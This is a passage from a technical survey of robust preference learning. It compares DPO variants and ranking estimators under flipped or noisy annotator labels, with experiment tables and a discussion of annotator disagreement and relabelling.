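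|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the judge used a linear link instead of a logistic one, ZPG lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. This experiment doesn't test heavy-tailed noise, because a linear link has no tail beyond a certain gap.

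Majority votes can also favour a policy with a lower average reward. Suppose a new policy earns 1 more than the old one in 90% of runs and 20 less in the other 10%. Its average reward is lower by 1.1, but a logistic judge would prefer it in 66% of single-run comparisons. In their theory, Zhang and Ying deal with this by having the judge compare average returns over large batches of runs, though they acknowledge that people may not be able to average so many.

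For a fixed list of options, the simplest method is to count wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, define an option's score as its probability of beating a randomly chosen option. If all pairs share the same increasing link, these scores put the options in the same order as their rewards. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, counting wins finds the top options with nearly as few comparisons as the best possible method, whatever the choice probabilities. In simulations with 500 options, counting made no errors when the scores were far enough apart for the theorem to apply. A method based on the Bradley-Terry model was accurate for Bradley-Terry and probit choices but often failed for others.

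Counting wins is unreliable when some options face stronger opponents than others. In men's tennis results from 2000 to 2018, it ranked David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) uses this example to argue for a version of maximum score that picks the ranking agreeing with the most comparisons. The method allows raters to differ in reliability, and each rater to be more reliable on some pairs than others, as long as every rater is more likely than not to prefer the better option.

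The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method misordered in the simulations with 100 options and 10,000 raters. In the rows for rankings, each rater ranked three to five options, and the middle column is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

| Simulated data | Counting wins | Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs; accuracy 55–95%, whatever the distance | 8.94 | 6.37 | 2.25 |
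| Rankings; worst quarter of options get occasional large boosts | 32.23 | 4.35 | 0.07 |
| Pairs; Bradley-Terry is correct | 7.10 | 3.76 | 6.48 |
| Rankings; Plackett-Luce is correct | 35.74 | 2.37 | 5.81 |

The boosts in the second row resemble contamination that affects only some options. They occur 30% of the time, so the better option still wins most comparisons and maximum score is almost unaffected. But when the parametric model is correct, maximum score makes around twice as many mistakes. Zhang and Chen attribute this loss to the much wider range of choice patterns that the method allows.

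The ranking that agrees with the most comparisons is hard to compute, since 100 options have about 10^158 possible orders. Zhang and Chen use a local search that may not find the best ranking.

### Errors that a free link cannot absorb

A single free link can represent Student-t noise with any degrees of freedom, lapses at any constant rate, or both, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. However, the analyst can no longer recover the scale of the reward. The scale doesn't matter if the developer only uses the reward to train a policy within a fixed limit on drift, but it does if they want to add the reward to something else, such as a penalty for unsafe answers, because the data can't determine how much reward a given penalty should outweigh.

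A free link also cannot represent errors whose rate depends on the options. In the earlier example of annotators who lapse more often on long answers, a gap of 2 between long answers gives the same choice share as a gap of 1.12 between short ones, so any single link must treat the two gaps as equal. Maximum score can tolerate the different lapse rates because annotators still choose the better answer more than half the time in both cases.

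Maximum score is also biased when errors favour one kind of answer. In the earlier example of annotators who skim 10% of the time and then choose the longer answer, a shorter answer wins a majority only when it is better by more than ln 1.25, or 0.22. Maximum score treats that point as a tie, so it credits the longer answer with an extra 0.22, the same bias that the lapse model had. An analyst could estimate the effect of length and subtract it, but could not tell from the choices alone whether annotators picked the longer answer because they were skimming or because they preferred it.

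## Tests on language-model preference data

No published experiment appears to have used a Student-t or Cauchy link to train a reward model or to run DPO on language-model data. The closest precedent is an appendix remark in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), which allows Student-t links with more than one degree of freedom but excludes the Cauchy link because Cauchy noise has no finite mean. The missing mean makes the model harder to interpret, but choice probabilities can still be computed because they require only the cumulative distribution function. Kallus's experiment with Qwen3-0.6B compared several links, none of them heavy-tailed.

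Researchers have tested the effect of contamination, typically by reversing a random share of the labels in a preference dataset, training a model on the result and checking how much worse it gets. These tests provide evidence about flipped labels, but only indirect evidence about heavy-tailed noise.

### How existing losses treat a flipped label

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses a contamination model in which a fraction ε < 1/2 of the preference pairs have flipped labels. It examines which versions of DPO are redescending, meaning that a flipped label loses its influence as the model assigns that label a lower probability.

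Two of these versions start from a known flip rate. The exact likelihood for that case is the flip link described earlier, (1 − ε)F(t) + εF(−t). *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) shows how conservative DPO replaces the logarithm of this sum with a weighted sum of two logarithms, which gives an upper bound on the loss. Robust DPO, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts instead of adding. With ℓ(t) for the ordinary DPO loss at gap t, its loss is

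[(1 − ε)ℓ(t) − εℓ(−t)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true label. But the correction does not identify which labels are wrong, and it increases the pull of each wrong label. The table gives the pull of one comparison on its own gap, with ε set to 10%.

| Loss | Tie | Chosen option worse by 2 | by 5 | by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
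| Conservative DPO | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Exact flip likelihood | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.00000001 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO are not redescending, because the pull settles at a constant above zero as the gap grows. They say the same of IPO, whose squared loss makes the pull grow in proportion to the gap.

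Their proof for a fifth method, Dr. DPO, contains an error. Dr. DPO weights each comparison by p^(1/β′) divided by its average, where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and β′ is a tuning constant. The loss is defined with an average over the whole dataset, but the theorem uses an average over the flipped comparisons alone, which keeps their average weight at 1 however improbable they are. With the correct average, the weight of a flipped comparison goes to zero as p does, so Dr. DPO is redescending.

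The paper's broader claim that no existing alignment method redescends is therefore too strong. The lapse model that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 and the exact flip likelihood in the table also redescend. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies another family of non-convex losses, which includes the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t). Its gradient magnitude, p(1 − p), also vanishes as p approaches 0.

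### What Hölder-DPO does to the gradient

Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the gradient of each comparison by p^γ, where γ is a positive tuning constant. A choice with a probability of 1% keeps a hundredth of its pull if γ = 1 and a ten-thousandth if γ = 2. They get this factor by replacing the KL divergence behind maximum likelihood with a more robust measure of the difference between two distributions. The loss they actually train with is, for each comparison,

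−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ).

The theory needs a "tail assumption" that the average of p^γ over the flipped labels, with p computed under the true model, is close to zero. With γ = 2, p^γ is 0.00004 for a flipped label at a reward gap of 5, but 0.07 at a gap of 1 and 0.25 at a tie. The assumption therefore describes errors on easy comparisons, and mistakes between two similar answers violate it.

At γ = 1 the loss is the squared-error criterion from the discussion of robust fitting, apart from a constant. At γ = 2, the setting in all their main experiments, it becomes −3p² + 2p³. Add the loss for a choice to the loss for its reversal and the sum is always −1. This makes the loss symmetric, like the unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues. If a fraction ρ of labels are random flips, the average loss is

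(1 − 2ρ) × (loss on the true labels) − ρ,

which has its minimum in the same place as the loss on clean labels. With unlimited data, random flips at any rate below one half leave the best fit unchanged, and this would be true even if the loss were not redescending.

The symmetry makes Hölder-DPO less useful for estimating the rewards themselves. If 75% of people choose A over B, DPO fits a reward gap of ln 3, but the Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 2 keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the other comparisons or the end of training can limit the gap. In effect, the method maximizes a smoothed count of correctly ordered pairs, as Horowitz's version of the maximum score estimator does, so it learns which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

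### Hölder-DPO's experiments

In the most controlled test, Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT-2 large continue the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's scores for the continuations to determine the true preferences. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs, and trained on that set. Hölder-DPO produced the most positive text at every flip rate, and its text became only slightly less positive as the rate rose.

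The fitted model also gives an estimate of the flip rate. The estimated share of correct labels is

mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)),

and the method then flags that many of the least probable labels as wrong. These are the results with 40% of the labels flipped:

| γ | Average sentiment score | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged labels that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
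| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The method found about 55% of the flips at γ = 2 and about 86% at γ = 6. An analyst who did not know the true flip rate could not tell that 6 was the better setting. The jump in sentiment score between γ = 1 and γ = 2 is roughly what one would expect from the symmetry. Under squared error, a 40% flip rate limits the best gap for any one pair to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, a limit that does not apply at γ = 2.

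The dialogue tests of Hölder-DPO used Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. Two small base models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, were trained on 42,500 examples with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models and detected flipped labels nearly perfectly. Detection is probably easy on this dataset, because a model that has learned to recognize GPT-4's style can identify a flipped label without evaluating the content.

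On OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of labels flipped, the win rates were as follows.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The gain over DPO is about five percentage points on each model. GPT-4.1 nano judged the dialogue tests, and Bakshi and colleagues measured that model's tendency to pick the first answer. Such a bias would distort the win rates themselves more than the ranking of the methods.

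### A quarter of the labels in Anthropic HH

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original Anthropic HH data, without adding any flips, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged comparisons raised the win rate of every method they tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data.

The 25% is hard to interpret because the formula also counts honest disagreement as error. Suppose a dataset has no errors and 75% of annotators prefer the better answer in every pair. If the model has learned these probabilities exactly, the means of p, p² and p³ are 0.625, 0.4375 and 0.320. The estimated share of correct labels is then 0.85, which gives an estimated error rate of 15%. If training has instead pushed the gaps towards infinity, as the loss at γ = 2 encourages, p is near 1 for the majority's labels and near 0 for the minority's,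 and the estimated error rate is 25%.

No one relabeled the flagged comparisons. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some and print two, both involving requests that a model should refuse. In one, the user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. The annotator preferred a vague answer that warned about being found out to one that explained how to conceal a camera in a copy of a household object. Fujisawa and colleagues treat this as a flipped label because the rejected answer is more helpful. But the dataset also covers harmlessness, and by that standard the annotator chose correctly.

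Cleaning may still have helped for the reason they give, that such pairs confuse the model. A better win rate after removal shows that the removed comparisons were unhelpful for that test, but not that they were mistakes.

### One reliability weight per comparison

Luo and colleagues, whose limit on detecting flips came up earlier, give every comparison its own error rate. In their method, reliability-weighted DPO, the probability of the recorded label is

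w p + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the comparison counts as in DPO, at w = 1/2 it has no effect, and at w = 0 the method trains on the reversed label.

If every comparison had a free weight w, the model could discount any label that contradicted its predictions, so Luo and colleagues penalize lowering w. With u = −log w, the penalty is λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ, and aλ²/2 from there on. The initial slope λ keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. The penalty levels off, so it stays finite even for a full reversal, which the method can make when the contradiction is strong enough.

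The algorithm starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and training the policy. To compute the weights, it divides each gap by a robust estimate of the gaps' standard deviation, because gaps grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels.

R3M, which Alexander Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2024, also has one extra parameter per comparison, but it adds the parameter to the reward gap and penalizes it in proportion to its size. For a given gap, the best value of the parameter grows only until the comparison's gradient has fallen to the penalty per unit. R3M therefore caps the gradient from a flipped label without removing it, and it cannot reverse the label.

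In the simulations, choices followed a linear reward, and Luo and colleagues flipped some labels only on comparisons with a true reward gap of at least 3.5. Their method flagged 95% of these flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. A logistic version of the per-comparison shift flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the correct ones.

The results were closer when labels were flipped at random. The average error in the weights, relative to their true size, was 0.381 for the new method, 0.385 for the exact likelihood with one flip rate for everyone, and 0.632 for DPO. Estimating thousands of separate weights therefore barely reduced the error compared with estimating a single number. It helped more when there were no flips, with an error of 0.178 against 0.311 for the single-rate likelihood. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with correct labels, which an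 analyst with a contaminated dataset would have to obtain first.

### Fine-tuning with 10 to 30% flipped labels

Luo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. The strongest competitor was *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which uses the model's current gap to divide each comparison among three states (correct, flipped and tied) and mixes a separate loss for each. Robust and conservative DPO received the true flip rate. A reward model judged answers to 2,000 prompts. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, averaged over three runs.

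| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Reliability-weighted DPO trained with 30% of its labels flipped still beat a model trained with no flipped labels. Several details suggest that identifying the flipped labels is not the main reason for this result.

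The method never reversed a label in these runs. At the settings Luo and colleagues chose, a label that contradicts the model by two standard deviations gets a weight of 0.64, and no label can fall below 0.54. Reversing a label would add about 3.5 units from the penalty term, while treating it as nearly uninformative adds about 1.6 units from the penalty and fit terms combined. Luo and colleagues describe this as a conservative response to uncertain flags. The method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others. Flips made up only 24% of the flagged labels when 10% of all labels were flipped, and 50% when 30% were flipped.

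PLC-DPO did just as well without identifying which labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections from the final model and found them spread evenly across the labels. When 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, the flipped labels received those same shares of the total correction.

Reliability-weighted DPO also had a large advantage on the unflipped data. After one pass, it scored 48.8 and DPO scored 37.8, both against DPO after two passes. With 30% flips, the one-pass scores were 31.6 and 26.4, so the advantage after one pass was smaller on the flipped data. UltraFeedback may have natural errors that the method corrects, or the reweighting may simply change how far training moves the model. That distance matters here, since a second pass alone raised DPO's score from 37.8 to 50.

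On held-out comparisons with unflipped labels, however, DPO ordered the two answers correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.2% for reliability-weighted DPO, both trained with 30% flips. Conservative DPO was the most accurate, at 66.9%, but had the lowest win rate. Someone who wanted to learn people's rewards, and not just to produce answers that a judge likes, would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from these runs.

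### What random flips leave out

Reversing labels at random creates exactly the errors that the flip model assumes, which are unrelated to the prompt, the annotator or the length of the text. A method built on that model should therefore pass a test that uses such labels, and algebra alone shows that a symmetric loss will.

Random flips also do little harm to the ranking of options. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with Gaussian features and random flips, the direction of the fitted weights was off by an average of 0.383 radians under DPO and 0.374 under the best method. The previous section's result for elliptical features explains this similarity. The robust methods mainly corrected the scale of the weights.

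Label errors do more harm when they are tied to a feature. Luo and colleagues also concentrated the flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference and gave the features a skewed distribution. At a flip rate of 20%, their method reduced the angular error from 0.424 to 0.376 radians. At 40%, every method, including DPO, was off by about 1.02 radians. Annotators who reward length or confident wording make errors of this kind, but no experiment described here injected such errors into language-model data.

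Tests on the original labels avoid this problem, but no one knows which of those labels are wrong. Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5% against DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. When they trained on unaltered UltraFeedback labels, PLC-DPO beat DPO on all seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B but lost on two with Qwen2.5-1.5B, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%. These are real improvements on natural data in most settings, but they are weak evidence that PLC-DPO repaired wrong labels, given how evenly it spread its corrections in Luo and colleagues' test.

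### Errors, minority views and expert judgement

Every method here identifies errors by their disagreement with the fitted model, which mostly reflects the majority. These methods therefore cannot distinguish someone who clicked the wrong button from someone with unusual taste or an expert who notices a mistake that others miss.

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer a fluent answer containing a factual error, and the 20% who spot the error choose the other answer. DPO learns a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer. A flip model, which is designed to correct for labelling errors, makes the reward worse. With an error rate of 10%, it raises the gap to 1.95, and with a rate of 20%, it treats every expert's choice as an error and makes the gap infinite.

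Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often several per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and the prompt had more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%.

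Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the reasons from the text instead of asking the annotators, but it counts against treating every dissenting label as a flipped label. They also found that ordinary reward models favour one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agree, even when trained on every annotator's label. A reward model's confident disagreement with a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is a mistake.

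Some researchers deliberately count such variation as noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists human subjectivity alongside irrational and inconsistent behaviour as sources of noise in preferences, and argues that more data will not remove it. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, calls the variation between users in PRISM a scientific signal and asks whether the goal should be an average reward, a reward for each group or a personal one. A sincere minority choice is a correct observation if the target is each person's own reward, but noise if the target is what most people prefer. Even then, it carries information about the size of the majority's preference.

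Relabelling could separate the cases, but little has been done. In the largest example, described in *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels in two datasets did the relabelling. It reversed the labels that differed from its predictions, 25% of those in HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data) and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summaries. DPO's win rate against the model it started from rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on the first dataset and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the second. *RLTHF* infers that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. The reversals would also have made the data more uniform by overruling every minority view, and a more uniform dataset is easier to learn from.

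Comparisons between groups of annotators suggest that expertise affects preference labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared how highly educated annotators with special training and annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of answers, on topics that included mathematics and logical reasoning. The trained group agreed with an AI judge on 64% of the pairs and the public on 44%. Agreement with an AI judge doesn't prove that the trained group was right, but a reward model fitted mainly to the public's labels would flag some of the trained group's choices as errors, and those may be the labels most worth keeping.

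Careful relabelling seems to find real mistakes when an answer can be checked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with language models that had verification tools reproduced a set of human-verified labels better than people working alone, particularly on objective tasks. But even trained annotators kept finding pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context, where they could not say with confidence which answer was better. Those pairs may have no correct label.

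Asking people the same question again checks their consistency without comparing them to the majority, since someone with an unusual but settled view will repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues used repeated ratings to identify the less consistent annotators. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.
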